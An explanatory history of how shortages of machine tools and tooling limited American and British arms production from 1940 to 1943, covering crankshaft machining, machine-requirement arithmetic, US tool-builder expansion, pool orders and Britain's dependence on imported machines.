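# Machine tools, jigs and fixtures as a limit on wartime production in the United States and Britain, 1940–1943

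## What machine tools and tooling do, and why a rise in output needs them first

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, milling machine, grinder or press, that cuts or forms metal into parts. Aircraft engines, tanks, guns and shells consist largely of parts made on these machines, and so do machine tools themselves. Between 1940 and 1943 the United States and Britain tried to multiply their output of weapons, and machine tools were among the first things to run short in both countries.

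A factory needs tooling as well as machines, which means the jigs, fixtures, dies, gauges and cutting tools that it makes or buys for one particular product. A factory can switch a lathe from lorry shafts to aircraft shafts, but a die made to forge one engine's crankshaft is useless once the engine changes.

A factory needs both machine tools and tooling before it can make the first part. In 1942 Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* reported that most weapons then in use had left the factory about six months earlier, that the factories had opened in 1941, and that their owners had ordered the machine tools late in 1940. Lead time, the time between ordering something and having it ready for use, could be long for machine tools even before the rush of orders. In the autumn of 1939 Time's *Bottlenecks* described the tool builders, the firms that make machine tools, as mostly small family concerns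 whose work was close to a craft and could take two years on a specialised machine.

In August 1940 the US War Department let aircraft firms buy jigs, dies, tools, fixtures, materials and other equipment before signing their contracts. These items cost more than the new plants, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. That total includes materials, so the tooling alone cost less than the total.

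### One crankshaft, from forging to inspection

A piston engine's crankshaft converts the pistons' back-and-forth movement into rotation. In the Rolls-Royce Merlin engine, which powered the Spitfire fighter and the Lancaster bomber, the crankshaft weighed 107 pounds, and the engine eventually produced close to 2,000 horsepower (Raymond, 2017, *The Evolution of Crankshaft Design*). The shaft has cylindrical journals, which run in the engine's bearings, and crankpins, which carry the connecting rods, with webs joining the two. Fatigue cracks usually began at the corner where a pin or journal met a web, or at the edge of a hole, so the radius of a corner or the polish around an oil hole could determine how long the shaft lasted. Each such refinement required another machining operation. One of them, boring out the pins and journals, almost doubled a crank's fatigue strength under twisting in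 tests that Raymond cites.

To make a crankshaft, a forge heats a length of alloy steel and hammers or squeezes it into rough shape between two dies, which are shaped blocks. An engine maker could leave this to a steel firm. Oates (1944), in *The Gipsyqueen II*, described English Steel Corporation forging and heat-treating the crankshaft for a de Havilland engine, while de Havilland machined the connecting rods itself. Good dies also reduce the work that machine tools have to do later. According to *The Manufacture of Alloy Stampings* (1936), a few blows of the hammer brought aluminium-alloy engine parts so near their finished shape that very little metal remained to cut away.

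Machining comes next. *The Wright Whirlwind-Engine Production Methods* (Beatty, 1927) counted about 85 machining operations for the crankshaft of the Whirlwind, the American engine that took Charles Lindbergh across the Atlantic, and more for the master connecting rod. In a typical sequence, a lathe turns the journals, a milling machine shapes the webs, a drill opens the oil passages, and a grinder brings the bearing surfaces to their final size. For most of these operations the shaft sits in a fixture, which holds a part in position but doesn't guide the tool. For the oil holes it goes into a jig, which holds the part and also guides the cutting tool, usually through a hardened steel bush. With these devices, the operator doesn't have to measure or mark out the part.

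(Aircraft factories also use the word "jig" for something much bigger, a frame that holds parts in position during assembly. Thin aluminium sheet flexes, and aligning it was the main problem in putting an airframe together, as *The Jetmakers* explains.)

Factories use gauges to check that a part is within its permitted size, both during production and at the end. The simplest kind has two ends, one that must enter a hole and one that must not, and an inspector can learn to use it in minutes. On the Whirlwind, checks began with the forging. The forge left test pieces attached to the part, and inspectors tested the strength of these pieces before and after heat treatment.

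Tooling lets a manufacturer make interchangeable parts. In small-scale work a fitter can file a part until it fits its neighbour, but the two then have to stay together. Continental Motors, which made tank engines at Muskegon and Detroit, had a similar problem in 1942, when its workers drilled the front and rear sections of each crankcase twice so that the holes would match. In *Tank Engines Made on Converted Equipment*, Rogan (1942), who ran the company's aircraft-engine production, described two machines that would eliminate the second drilling by drilling all the holes in each section at once.

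Britain relied far more on interchangeability. *Factories and Plant* (Hornby, 1958), the official British history of wartime factory equipment, describes a group of six firms that shared the manufacture of Bristol aero-engines. Four motor-car companies made different components and sub-assemblies, and Austin and Bristol assembled the engines. An engine built from several companies' parts will run only if all the companies work to the same gauges.

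Tooling also changes who can do the work and on which machines. Continental bored the cylinder openings of its crankcases on an upright drill from 1906 or earlier, a poor choice for precision work. The method, in Rogan's words, was "building precision into the fixture". The crankcase slid over a post, a nut drew its finished face against rest pins, and another pin through a locating hole set the angle for each cylinder. A bearing in the fixture guided the boring bar, so the drill only had to turn it.

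British engine makers used the same principle to reduce their need for skilled machinists. Bristol split the master connecting rod of its Hercules engine into about 110 simple operations, most of which women new to the trade or semi-skilled men could do, according to a 1942 article reprinted in Torque Meter's *Summer 2008 Issue* (2008). At one Merlin factory, skilled workers had fallen to 4.6 per cent of the labour force by mid-1942. *Manufacturing the Rolls-Royce Merlin XX* (Oates, 1942) attributes this to the engine's design, which had gone several years without major change and so made very thorough tooling worthwhile. Much of the skilled work had moved to the tool room, the department that makes and repairs tooling.

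Making tooling was a large industry. Hornby puts British output for sale in 1944 at £21.4 million of cutting tools and dies, £8.6 million of jigs and fixtures, £3.3 million of gauges and £3.0 million of press tools. Nearly 90 per cent of the jigs and fixtures went to aircraft production. These figures exclude the tooling that manufacturers made in their own tool rooms.

### General-purpose, high-production and special-purpose machines

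Machine tools vary in how specialized they are. A general-purpose machine, such as an ordinary lathe, can do almost any work within its size if someone competent sets it up. Hornby describes how builders make machines more specialized in stages. They first design separate machines for subdivisions of a process such as turning or milling. They then make these automatic, so that each machine repeats one operation or a series of them. Finally, they produce multiple automatics, which work at several points at once.

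The result is a high-production machine tool. It is still a standard machine, because a factory can switch it to another product, though the switch takes time and expensive new tooling. Special-purpose machines, such as lathes for turning shell cases and machines for rifling gun barrels, are designed for a single product or operation.

In two years, Continental's plant went from adapting old lathes to ordering machines designed for higher output. To machine the valve holes in cylinder heads, the company first replaced the turrets on old turret lathes with fixtures, and an operator changed tools by hand through a series of cuts. When the government raised the schedule, Continental ordered a special-purpose machine that would finish four holes in one cycle and free nine turret lathes for other work. For rocker arms, it instead chose a high-production automatic with five or six times the output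 of the lathe it replaced, and kept the lathes for spare parts.

At low volume, a special machine would stand idle for most of the day, and it becomes a liability when the product changes. The British Air Ministry worried about this when it planned a factory near Liverpool for the new Napier Sabre engine, so it insisted on a large proportion of general-purpose machinery that would let the factory switch to any other engine. Deliveries did not start until 1942, and Hornby reports that each Sabre took far more labour than any other type of engine, which he attributes partly to the choice of machines. The engine was still under test in 1939 and the factory had troubles of several kinds, so the machines were not the only cause, but flexibility clearly required more labour.

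### How many machines a programme needs

Suppose a factory is to make Q units a month and each unit takes h machine-hours. Each machine is available for H hours a month and does useful work for a share u of them. The number of machines the factory needs is then

N = Qh / (Hu)

Suppose a factory has to make 400 engines a month at 2,000 machine-hours each, or 800,000 machine-hours in total. Running two shifts, it has each machine available for 400 hours a month and busy for 80 per cent of that time. Each machine therefore supplies 320 hours, and the factory needs 2,500 machines. With one shift, each machine would be available for only 200 hours, and the factory would need 5,000.

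Real programmes had similar ratios. At the end of 1941, Britain wanted another 1,000 Rotol variable-pitch propellers a month. The scheme took rather more than 1,000 machine tools, or about one for each extra propeller a month. At the hours assumed above, that would be more than 300 machine-hours per propeller, but this is a rough estimate because Hornby does not give the hours the machines actually worked.

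Under the formula, a factory can raise output only by adding machines, running them longer, keeping them busier, or cutting h through better tooling and faster machines. Planners pursued all of these in 1940 and 1941, and adding machines was the slowest.

### Why orders for tools surge

The formula gives the stock of machines that a level of output requires. Tool builders receive orders for the change in that stock, which can be far out of proportion to the rise in output.

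In a second example, an industry has 1,000 machines and replaces 50 a year as they wear out. The government wants 50 per cent more output within a year. If hours and methods stay the same, the industry needs 500 additional machines as well as the usual 50, so its orders for machine tools rise to 550, eleven times the normal rate. If the government allowed two years, orders would still run at 300 a year, six times the normal rate. Once the industry reaches its new level, orders fall back to replacements, perhaps 75 a year for a stock of 1,500.

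Economists call this the accelerator effect. It makes tool building an unstable trade in peacetime, and in war it makes demand peak at the start of a programme, before the tool builders have had time to expand. It also gives them reason to be cautious about expanding. Time magazine remarked in 1942 that the builders were doing ten normal years' work in one and might have little to do until 1954.

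British army supply followed this pattern closely. According to Hornby, the Ministry of Supply, which equipped the army, needed 45,000 machine tools for its production programmes between the outbreak of war and the end of 1940. Its needs then fell to 26,000 in each of the next two years, 11,000 in 1943 and 4,000 in 1944.

Aircraft production continued to need large numbers of new machine tools. The Ministry of Aircraft Production required 16,612 machines for engines, propellers and accessories in 1942, 11,299 in 1943 and still 10,734 in 1944, when engine output peaked. Growth and wear can hardly account for so many. Hornby attributes much of the demand to new types of engine and major modifications to existing ones, along with a rising need for spares. A redesigned part may need a different cut, which may in turn require a different machine, so a factory can go on ordering tools even when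 its output is flat.

The Merlin engine went through 24 versions, called marks. Rolls-Royce's Glasgow factory was making at least five types in 1943 and at least ten in 1944. By the end of the war, total spending on machine tools at some engine factories had reached three times the amount first provided, though the tools in use at any one time were worth much less. The factory that Ford ran in Manchester avoided most of these changes because the government let it concentrate on essentially one type of Merlin. It reached 900 engines a month, more than any other engine factory in Britain.

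Design changes affect tooling even more, because jigs and dies made for one design have no other use. The American motor industry routinely replaced such tooling every year. Around the beginning of 1940, *Time* noted, car makers had just paid for the tooling for one year's models and were already placing large orders for the next, in competition with the arms plants.

### Why the type of machine mattered more than the number

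A factory has to satisfy the formula separately for each type of machine, such as lathes, gear cutters and internal grinders. Hornby lists more than twenty main groups of standard machine tools, each with many types and sizes. If N<sub>i</sub> is the number of machines of type i and h<sub>i</sub> is the hours each unit spends on them, the factory's maximum monthly output is the smallest value of N<sub>i</sub>Hu / h<sub>i</sub> across all the types.

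Suppose 50 of the engine factory's 2,500 machines are gear grinders. If only 40 grinders arrive, the factory can make 320 engines a month instead of 400, even with every other machine in place. Another hundred lathes would not raise output. The grinders are the pacing item, the input whose late arrival delays the whole programme, so delivering them a month sooner brings the programme forward by a month.

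Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. When Continental fitted carbide cutting tools to the machines that turned its engine cylinders, turning became so fast that the next operation, cutting the cooling fins, held up the line.

Hornby sets machine tools apart from labour and buildings because, in his view, one machine could substitute for another only to a limited extent. Manufacturers could train new workers and move them to a new product. They could, and did, put almost any kind of production into vacant clothing factories or bus depots. But very few changes of product were possible without a change of machines.

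Until 1938 British planners assumed that a car-engine factory could switch to aero-engines once it had replaced some of its plant. An investigation that year found that very little of the existing plant would do. In 1942 and 1943, when specialised machines were unobtainable, the authorities simplified the design of a propeller so that firms new to the work could make it on general-purpose plant, but the attempt failed.

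Manufacturers could sometimes use old machines instead of new ones. A car factory took on the Armstrong Siddeley Cheetah, an engine for training aircraft, with only a modest addition of machines. Continental, at one count, had 740 old machines at work on tank engines and only 60 new ones installed or on order. But both engines were less demanding than a Merlin or a Hercules, and Rogan recommended old machines for limited quantities and for roughing cuts. Substitution worked best where volume was low or the part was easier to make, and making the special fixtures it required took time.

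In December 1941 Lord Beaverbrook, the Minister of Supply, told the British cabinet's Defence Committee that the country needed no more machine tools beyond replacements and some special-purpose types, and that the aircraft factories should run the ones they had night and day. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, which wanted about 32,000 machine tools, replied that a factory working two shifts could realistically achieve no more than 165 per cent utilisation, presumably 1.65 times the hours of a single shift.

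The arithmetic partly supports Beaverbrook. In the illustrative engine factory, raising u from 80 to 88 per cent would add as much capacity as 250 extra machines, because the gain applies to the whole stock. But a lathe with spare hours cannot grind gears, and Hornby points out that many of the new tools were for new or modified designs. The committee kept the aircraft programme and examined its tool requirements more closely.

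Torpedo production is the clearest British case in which output followed the supply of machine tools. Between 1940 and March 1942 the Admiralty adopted five expansion schemes that together called for more than 4,000 machines. Of the 36 major parts of these schemes, 20 were what Hornby calls balancing plant, machines that filled gaps in an existing set. The Admiralty allowed at least twelve months for each scheme, the machines arrived on time, and from September 1941 output ran very close to plan.

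By contrast, Britain was making 6 Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns a month in March 1941 against a planned 300. The navy was pleading for 40 machine tools a week, and some of the machines for even a reduced scheme had still not arrived at the end of 1942. The comparison fits the idea that ordering the right types of tools early was more useful than placing a larger order later, though it does not prove that a lack of tools was the only problem with the gun's production.

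### Which products took the most machine tools

According to Hornby, aero-engines created the largest demand for machine tools in British war production. The table gives his figures for plant that the government paid for or committed itself to. The aircraft figures run from 1936 to September 1945 and include subcontractors. The tank and gun figures understate the totals because they cover only private contractors, not the state-owned ordnance factories.

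| Product | Plant, £ million | What the work called for |
|---|---|---|
| Aero-engines and accessories | 81.1 | The widest range of types, with many high-production machines |
| Airframes | 39.6 | Sheet-metal presses, large milling machines for wing spars |
| Propellers | 12.2 | Special-purpose and high-production machines |
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | over 20 | Mainly heavy standard machines |
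| Guns and carriages | 15 | About one-fifth special machines for barrels, the rest standard |

The Ministry of Supply spent nearly £100 million on plant for contractors. About half went on plant for gun ammunition, more than for tanks and guns together.

An engine is mostly machined metal, and one part can take a hundred operations. A factory for 400 engines a month started with about £3 million of machine tools, and at the planning stage its equipment cost two or three times as much as its building. An airframe is mostly formed sheet, which workers assemble in jigs, and it takes up floor space. The government committed £63.5 million to buildings for airframes, well above what it committed to airframe plant, and £36.0 million to buildings for engines. Engine factories needed more machines than airframe factories, and the gap would have been wider if they had not run their machines for more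 shifts. Frequent modification added to the engine factories' demand for machine tools, which was already the largest.

Hornby reckons that propeller factories needed at least as much machinery as engine factories, relative to the value of their output. Gun and tank manufacturers used mainly standard machines, so they competed directly with aircraft manufacturers for the same types.

### The two programmes, 1938–1943

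Britain began to rearm in earnest in 1936, when the government started paying for "shadow" factories to be run by firms from outside the aircraft industry, at first car makers. The United States started later. Its plants were making only about 100 military aircraft a month in 1938, according to *Production Goes to War*, an American wartime account. French and British orders then paid for much of the early growth in US capacity. According to the American official history, these orders brought forward the peak of US aircraft production by as much as a year.

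The dates that matter most for the supply of tools are these. The monthly figures are for aircraft of all types.

| Year | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | About 100 military aircraft a month; France and Britain begin to place orders | The government brings more firms into the shadow scheme |
| 1939 | About 200 military aircraft a month; Congress lifts the arms embargo in November | War from September; planners aim at 2,300 aircraft a month |
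| 1940 | President Roosevelt calls for 50,000 aircraft in May; firms may buy tooling ahead of contract from August | 1,665 aircraft in July; bombing and the dispersal of factories then cut output |
| 1941 | Lend-Lease, which supplies Allies without payment in cash, from March; war from December | 1,198 aircraft in January; a new bomber programme in December raises the target above 2,500 a month |
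| 1942 | Roosevelt sets targets of 60,000 aircraft for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943; the new aircraft plants are nearly all in place by the end of the year | 1,908 aircraft in March |
| 1943 | Plants begun in 1940–42 move into volume production | Output firmly reaches 2,300 a month by September |

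## How American tool builders expanded

In 1939 American tool builders sold about $200 million of machine tools, roughly equal to one month's sales by the country's car makers. In 1942 they sold more than six times as much. They did this mainly by hiring more workers and using their own plants more intensively, while the federal government took over much of the financial risk that had made them slow to start expanding.

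### A small trade used to slumps

Most American machine-tool builders were small. Time counted 350 plants in the spring of 1940, while another Time article mentioned some 800 family-owned units, a figure that may include makers of cutting tools and accessories. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), a Senate Select Committee on Small Business report from the Korean War, described an industry of about 300 companies, which on average had $800,000 invested and normally employed 200 to 250 people. Even Niles-Bement-Pond, one of the largest, had only $9 million of unfilled orders in February 1940, the biggest backlog in its history, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*.

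American machine tool output rose and fell sharply before the Second World War. According to Rosenblatt (2018), a secondary account of the American mobilization, it rose from 40,000 machines a year when the First World War began to 150,000 by 1919, fell to 10,000 a year between 1931 and 1934, and had recovered only to 34,000 by 1938. Customers had bought little in the meantime. Time reported a survey by Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland lathe builder, which found that 67 per cent of the nearly 121,000 machine tools at 251 companies in 1939 dated from before 1928.

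During the First World War the builders had put up much of the money for expansion themselves, and afterward they were left with empty plants and years of payments still to make. In 1940 most of them resisted pressure to expand and preferred to ration tools among their customers, and several told buyers to expect a wait of a year or more. This exasperated officials in Washington, but it was reasonable because foreign buyers had placed about half of the builders' orders by the spring of 1940, and a change in the war could have ended those foreign orders at any time.

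### How a machine tool was built

A builder already had the drawings and wooden casting patterns for a standard lathe, but it had to design a special-purpose machine before building it. An aircraft firm would send blueprints of what it wanted to make. The builder then worked out the operations, the machines they required and the order in which to place those machines on the factory floor, as Rosenblatt describes. It could design the new machines only after this planning.

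Next, a foundry poured iron into sand moulds to make the bed and the other heavy parts. Iron cools unevenly, and the remaining stresses can bend a casting slightly over the following months, especially once a cutter has removed its outer skin. Builders therefore gave large castings a rough cut, then let them stand, sometimes for months, before the finishing cuts. Alternatively, they heated the castings slowly in a furnace, which relieved the stresses sooner.

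The finishing cuts shaped the ways, the long tracks on which a lathe's carriage slides. An error in the ways reappears in every part the lathe makes, and machining alone did not usually leave them accurate enough, so a skilled fitter corrected them by hand. He spread a thin film of dye on a flat reference surface and rubbed it against the ways. The dye marked the high spots, which he shaved down with a hand scraper, and he repeated the process until the dye marked the whole surface evenly. This was slow work on a long bed, and it took years of practice to do well.

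Skilled workers also had to scrape the reference surfaces, and during the war even the iron for these became hard to get. According to American Machinist's *1940s*, the granite surface plate began when a machinist asked a sculptor at a monument company for a very flat tombstone to use instead.

Once the ways were true, fitters mounted the spindle, gears and screws and aligned each to the bed, doing more scraping where parts met. They ran the machine, measured its alignment, took trial cuts and corrected any faults. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business said a machine tool usually took 6 to 12 months to build. Design took little of that time for a standard machine.

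Machine tools were hard to mass-produce, partly because of the hand fitting and partly because builders made so few machines of any one kind. The committee counted over 300 types of machine tool. If the 34,000 machines made in 1938 had been spread evenly over 300 types, the industry would have made little more than a hundred of each, and each type came in several sizes from several firms. A review of the year in mechanical engineering, reprinted on a blog as *1941* (2013), remarked that the builders' output had normally been too small for them to use some of their own best machines economically.

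### What the expansion came to

| Year | Output, $ million | Machines | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 145 | 34,000 | 20,000 (probably too low) |
| 1939 | 200 | | 43,000 |
| 1940 | 400–450 | | |
| 1941 | 775 | | 100,000–110,000 |
| 1942 | About 1,300 | 307,000 | |
| 1943 | Probably 1,000–1,300 | | |

Figures for machine tool deliveries in 1941 conflict. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, published early in 1942, gave $840 million, but the National Machine Tool Builders' Association gave $775 million in figures that Time also printed. The association's figure is safer because it came from the industry's own trade body and is closer to an earlier official estimate. William Knudsen, who ran the government's Office of Production Management, told Congress in April 1941 that the industry's rate for the year was $750 million, in testimony printed in the Office for Emergency Management's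 *Defense* (1941). The higher total may cover more kinds of machine.

The association forecast $1.5 billion for 1942, and ten years later a government official told the Senate committee that output had reached $1.54 billion. He was comparing that year with a 1952 total that included presses and other forming machines, so his 1942 figure probably included them too. Cutting machines normally outsold forming machines by about four to one, which would put cutting machine output in 1942 at around $1.2 billion.

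Two other figures suggest a slightly higher total. In December 1942 the War Production Board, which had replaced Knudsen's office, said that tool builders had over $1 billion of unfilled orders and would need nine months to fill them. That implies output of at least $110 million a month, or $1.3 billion a year. Rosenblatt's count of 307,000 machines gives the same total if the average price was still about $4,300, as in 1938. So $1.3 billion is a fair estimate for cutting machines and probably the right figure to compare with the association's totals for earlier years.

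(The board's announcement, as the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) carried it in New Zealand, also put production at fifteen times the 1939 level. That would be $3 billion a year, which no other figure supports.)

The estimate for 1943 is rougher. American Machinist puts the peak of output in 1942, and official figures show that deliveries of metalworking machinery fell in 1943. But the builders began that year with more than $1 billion of orders in hand. Unless customers cancelled a large part of them, deliveries in 1943 must have been between $1 billion and the 1942 total.

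The sources also differ on employment. *1941* gives about 20,000 workers in 1938 and 100,000 in 1941, while *Time* gives 43,000 in 1939 and 110,000 in 1941. *Time*'s starting figure is more believable, because 20,000 workers would have had to turn out about $7,250 of machines each in 1938, a slump year, which is as much as each worker produced in the busy year of 1941.

On that basis, employment rose 2.6-fold between 1939 and 1941 and output per employee rose 1.5-fold, which together give the 3.9-fold rise in output. Longer hours, parts bought from other firms, longer runs of each model and higher prices must account for the gain per employee.

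### Longer hours and extra shifts

In 1940 Time's reporter found that all but a few of the 350 plants were working around the clock. But a year later, government statisticians found that about 75 per cent of the machines inside the plants were running one shift, five days a week. About 20 per cent ran two shifts and only 5 per cent ran a full 24 hours, according to The Pittsburgh Press' *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941).

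Both reports can be true, since a plant that runs a few grinders at night is open around the clock. But the second is the better guide to capacity, and it works out to an average of about 1.3 shifts per machine in May 1941, when machine tools had been a recognized bottleneck for a year. Running every machine for two shifts would have raised machine-hours by more than 50 per cent, and running three would have more than doubled them, without adding any machines.

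President Roosevelt had just asked for arms production 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and Knudsen appealed to the tool builders to adopt it first, but they didn't have enough skilled workers. Army draft boards were taking some of the craftsmen they did have, and the law forbade the president to exempt a whole occupation. Officials talked of changing the law and of sending drafted machinists back to their jobs.

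Extra shifts had a further advantage for tool builders, because the machines they needed for expansion were the ones their customers were waiting for. Suppose a builder with 100 machines on one shift wants to double its output. It can install another 100 machines, or it can hire a second shift and ship those 100 to an engine factory instead. *1941* reported that the more progressive firms had trained enough mechanics by that year to run two and three shifts, which let them send more of their product to defence plants. American Machinist credits the Monarch Machine Tool Company as the first firm in the country to move to two shifts for war work.

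### New workers and narrower jobs

If Time's payroll figures are right, at least 60 per cent of tool builders' employees at the end of 1941 had joined since 1939. Few of them could have served the trade's traditional long apprenticeship. Builders could still use them by splitting up skilled jobs, as Bristol did with its connecting rods. A newcomer learned one cut on one machine, while experienced workers kept the scraping, alignment and final tests.

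The number of experienced workers limited how fast tool builders could expand, because those workers also had to train the recruits. Warner & Swasey's expansion during the Korean War gives some idea of how much efficiency could fall. The company had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of the year, and its measure of efficiency fell from 90 to 57. If all the recruits had gone into production and stayed, a workforce 2.7 times as large would have produced only about 1.7 times as much.

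Many recruits did not stay. Bullard, a Connecticut builder, hired about 2,870 people over 14 months in 1951 and early 1952 and lost about 1,470, so it had to hire roughly two people for each worker it added.

Warner & Swasey told the senators that skilled workers had been easier to find after 1939. That is plausible after ten years of depression, though the supply was evidently running out by 1941. Even so, the company raised its output from 80 machines a month in 1939 to 300 in mid-1941, growing at about the same rate as the industry.

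### Subcontractors and new entrants

Builders could also subcontract work. At the end of 1940 Knudsen scolded the industry for subcontracting too little, but in April 1941 he told Congress that nobody needed persuading any longer.

Builders bought single parts and complete sub-assemblies from shops that had lost their normal trade or could not get materials for it. In other cases an outside firm made the whole machine. *1941* describes a General Motors plant building planers, the machines that cut long flat surfaces, from the patterns and designs of an established builder. Makers of printing presses and hoists did similar work. Using a proven design meant these firms did not have to design a machine or make patterns, and they already had foundries or machine shops suited to heavy iron parts. Some firms already made machinery alongside other products. Kingsbury, for example, stopped making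 toys and concentrated on machines for producing rifle bolts and shell cases.

Subcontracting probably added less to output than the attention it received in Washington suggests. An official told the Senate committee that subcontractors accounted for a little over 20 per cent of machine-tool output in 1952, which was more than they had contributed at the 1942 peak. If their share in 1942 was at most a fifth, the builders' own shops must have produced over $1 billion that year, more than five times the industry's entire output in 1939.

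Builders said they could subcontract only part of the work because of the accuracy it demanded. They may also have had a commercial reason for limiting it. In 1951 critics alleged that Bullard was delaying a contract for a General Motors division to make Bullard lathes because it feared creating a competitor. Bullard denied this, and the Air Force said it had seen no delaying tactics. Even so, builders had an incentive to avoid creating competitors, and it would have been as strong in 1941.

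### More floor space and longer runs

By the end of 1940 the industry had expanded its floor space by 30 per cent and doubled its sales, so output per square foot had risen by about half. Larger additions followed. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that built factories and leased them to manufacturers, paid for 35 new machine-tool plants, according to Rosenblatt. American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change* records that Giddings & Lewis enlarged its main works in Wisconsin at the government's request. Warner & Swasey was running an additional plant by the time its output peaked at 750 machines a month in mid-1943.

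New buildings were slow to help because they needed machine tools too. Mason Britton, the former publisher of American Machinist, went to Washington to work out priorities for machine tools. He found officials convinced that the country needed new plants, but most did not realize that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

Builders also made more machines of each kind. In 1941 they made an unusually large number of standard machines, and the government encouraged newcomers to copy well-known designs. The 307,000 machines built in 1942 average about a thousand of each type if spread over the same 300 types, compared with little more than a hundred in 1938. Runs of that length make it worthwhile to build fixtures for the parts and to use some of the builders' own high-production machines. Cincinnati, one of the largest firms, once completed 1,000 machines in four weeks.

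Demand for special-purpose machines tended to hold down the number of machines the builders could make, because each design took up designers' time and could hardly share a production run with anything else. The president of the builders' association said in 1942 that the industry had designed and built hundreds of these machines so that aircraft-engine makers could change from small lots to mass production. One of them drilled and finished the holes in an aluminium crankcase in 23 minutes, a job that had taken 2 hours 12 minutes. That machine did the work of nearly six of the old set-ups, so a count of machines delivered understates what the customers gained.

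### Government money for plant

A builder considering a new shop in 1940 had to consider what it would be worth after the war. Tax rules normally let the builder deduct about 5 per cent of the cost from its profits each year. After three years of war work it would have deducted only about 15 per cent, and a slump might then begin.

Taxes on excess profits made matters worse for tool builders in particular. They had little capital relative to their wartime sales, which exposed them to the tax, and they had always been short of money for expansion.

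The Second Revenue Act of 1940 let firms deduct the full cost of defence plant from taxable profits over five years, at 20 per cent a year. This helped builders that were making good profits and were willing to own the plant.

The Defense Plant Corporation offered leases to firms that were unwilling to pay for expansion themselves. The corporation paid for the plant and kept the title. The company ran it, kept the profits and had the right to buy it at the end of the emergency. If nobody wanted the plant then, the government bore the loss.

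### How a pool order worked

Neither arrangement dealt with the risk of building machines before they were ordered. A tool builder normally started a machine when a customer ordered it, and the customer normally ordered it after signing a contract for engines or guns. The government might know in January that it wanted a new engine factory, but the company that was to run it might not order its lathes until July. If the lathes took nine months to build, they would arrive the following April. A builder that started in January could have them ready in October, but it would be spending its own money on machines that nobody had agreed to buy.

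Under a pool order, the government agreed to buy machine tools before anyone knew which factory would use them. Officials estimated how many machines of each type the arms programmes would need, and the Defense Plant Corporation placed the order. Rosenblatt reports that the builder received 30 per cent of the price in advance.

For example, on an order for 100 lathes at $10,000 each, the corporation commits itself to $1 million and pays $300,000 at once, which the builder uses to order castings and motors and to hire. Six months later an engine maker signs its contract and needs 20 lathes. The builder assigns it 20 from the pool, subject to the priority ratings that set the order in which customers were served, and the engine maker pays the $200,000. The government's commitment falls to 80 machines, and the builder repays or credits the $60,000 advanced on those 20. If no customer buys the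 last ten lathes, the government has to take them.

The builder no longer had to finance months of unfinished work or guess whether the customer would still be there at the end. The government carried the risk of a wrong forecast. In return, the pool let work start earlier, at the date of the forecast, though the machines took no less time to build.

Rosenblatt says that the corporation lent the industry $284 million in 1941, $1.3 billion in 1942 and $223 million in 1943. These sums look too large to be loans for the builders' own plant, since the industry's total investment was about $240 million in 1952, based on the Senate committee's average of $800,000 a company. The sums were more probably the value of the machines that the government committed to buy. If so, the commitments of 1942 were as large as that year's whole output.

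Pool orders depended on estimates of demand for each type of machine, and these could be badly wrong, as an order from the Korean War shows. In September 1951 the government ordered 757 lathes of one type through Bullard, to be built by General Motors at about $90,000 each, more than double the price of Bullard's own. The Air Force was so short of them that month that it urged the government to go ahead regardless of price. By November Bullard could find no buyers, because the Air Force had cut its programme and other machines could do some of the work. The government cancelled the order in February 1952, a few weeks before the first lathe was due.

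### The peak and the fall in orders

By December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the builders were delivering $100 million of machine tools a month. The War Production Board then asked for $166 million a month in 1942, or $2 billion over the year. The builders fell about $700 million short. Most of the billion-dollar backlog that remained in December 1942 could be attributed to that shortfall.

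New orders collapsed soon afterwards. If Rosenblatt's figures measure the government's orders, these fell by more than 80 per cent in 1943. Deliveries held up longer because the builders still had a backlog, which is presumably why Warner & Swasey's best month came in mid-1943.

The US Department of Commerce's *Survey of Current Business* (1944) reported that shipments of non-electrical machinery rose 20 per cent in 1943, to $11.9 billion, while those of metalworking machinery declined. The department said the decline came because industry had virtually finished retooling for war. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) reported that plant construction also fell steadily through 1944.

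The slump the builders had feared came after the war. They had made about 800,000 machine tools, and 300,000 of them came back onto the market as surplus. The government sold many at 20 cents on the dollar, and sold them to schools for 5 cents or less. The Des Moines University of Lawsonomy, whose standing as a school was in dispute, paid $4,480 for 62 machines that had cost the government $204,000, and reportedly resold 45 of them for more than $120,000.

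No builder could compete with the government's surplus sales, and by July 1950 the industry's deliveries had fallen to $25 million a month. When the Korean War brought orders back, the builders asked the Senate committee to make sure that the government would not sell off its surplus the same way again.

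## How Britain expanded its own output and relied on American machines

British tool builders made about 37,000 machines in 1939 and 95,788 in 1942, or 2.6 times as many. American builders increased their sales more than sixfold over the same three years. Britain covered much of its shortfall with American machines and had almost no other source for some of the types its engine, gun and fuze factories most needed.

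### Why Britain bought abroad before the war

Britain was buying American machine tools as early as 1855, for its rifle factory at Enfield. British builders were strongest in heavy machines for shipyards, locomotive works and gun makers. The car, clock and electrical industries that grew up later needed automatic machines for making small parts in large numbers, and foreign firms developed most of these, as Hornby describes. By 1935 about a quarter of the machine tools going into British factories came from abroad.

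This made business sense for a British builder. Orders rose and fell sharply, so a firm did best by making a few types that home and export customers together would buy steadily. British demand for the more specialised automatic machines was small, and for a few of them world demand barely required more than one manufacturer. Leading British builders therefore imported foreign machines and sold them beside their own. One of these builders, Alfred Herbert, had been a large importer of American tools for many years, according to a minister's answer in Parliament in August 1940 (Hansard, 1940).

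Britain also had only 7 per cent of the world export trade in machine tools in 1937, against 48 per cent for Germany and 35 per cent for the United States. A country at war can divert its exports to its own factories, and Britain had less to divert.

Rearmament made Britain more dependent on foreign machine tools, partly by its own choice. In 1936 the armed services estimated that they would need at least £11 million of machine tools over about two and a half years, when British builders were making little more than £6 million a year for all their customers. The government did not want rearmament to hold back civil industry or exports. David Lloyd George, who had been Minister of Munitions in the First World War, proposed that the state should make machine tools, but ministers had no intention of doing so. In July 1936 the government and the trade agreed instead to let in more foreign machines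 duty-free, so that British builders could keep exporting.

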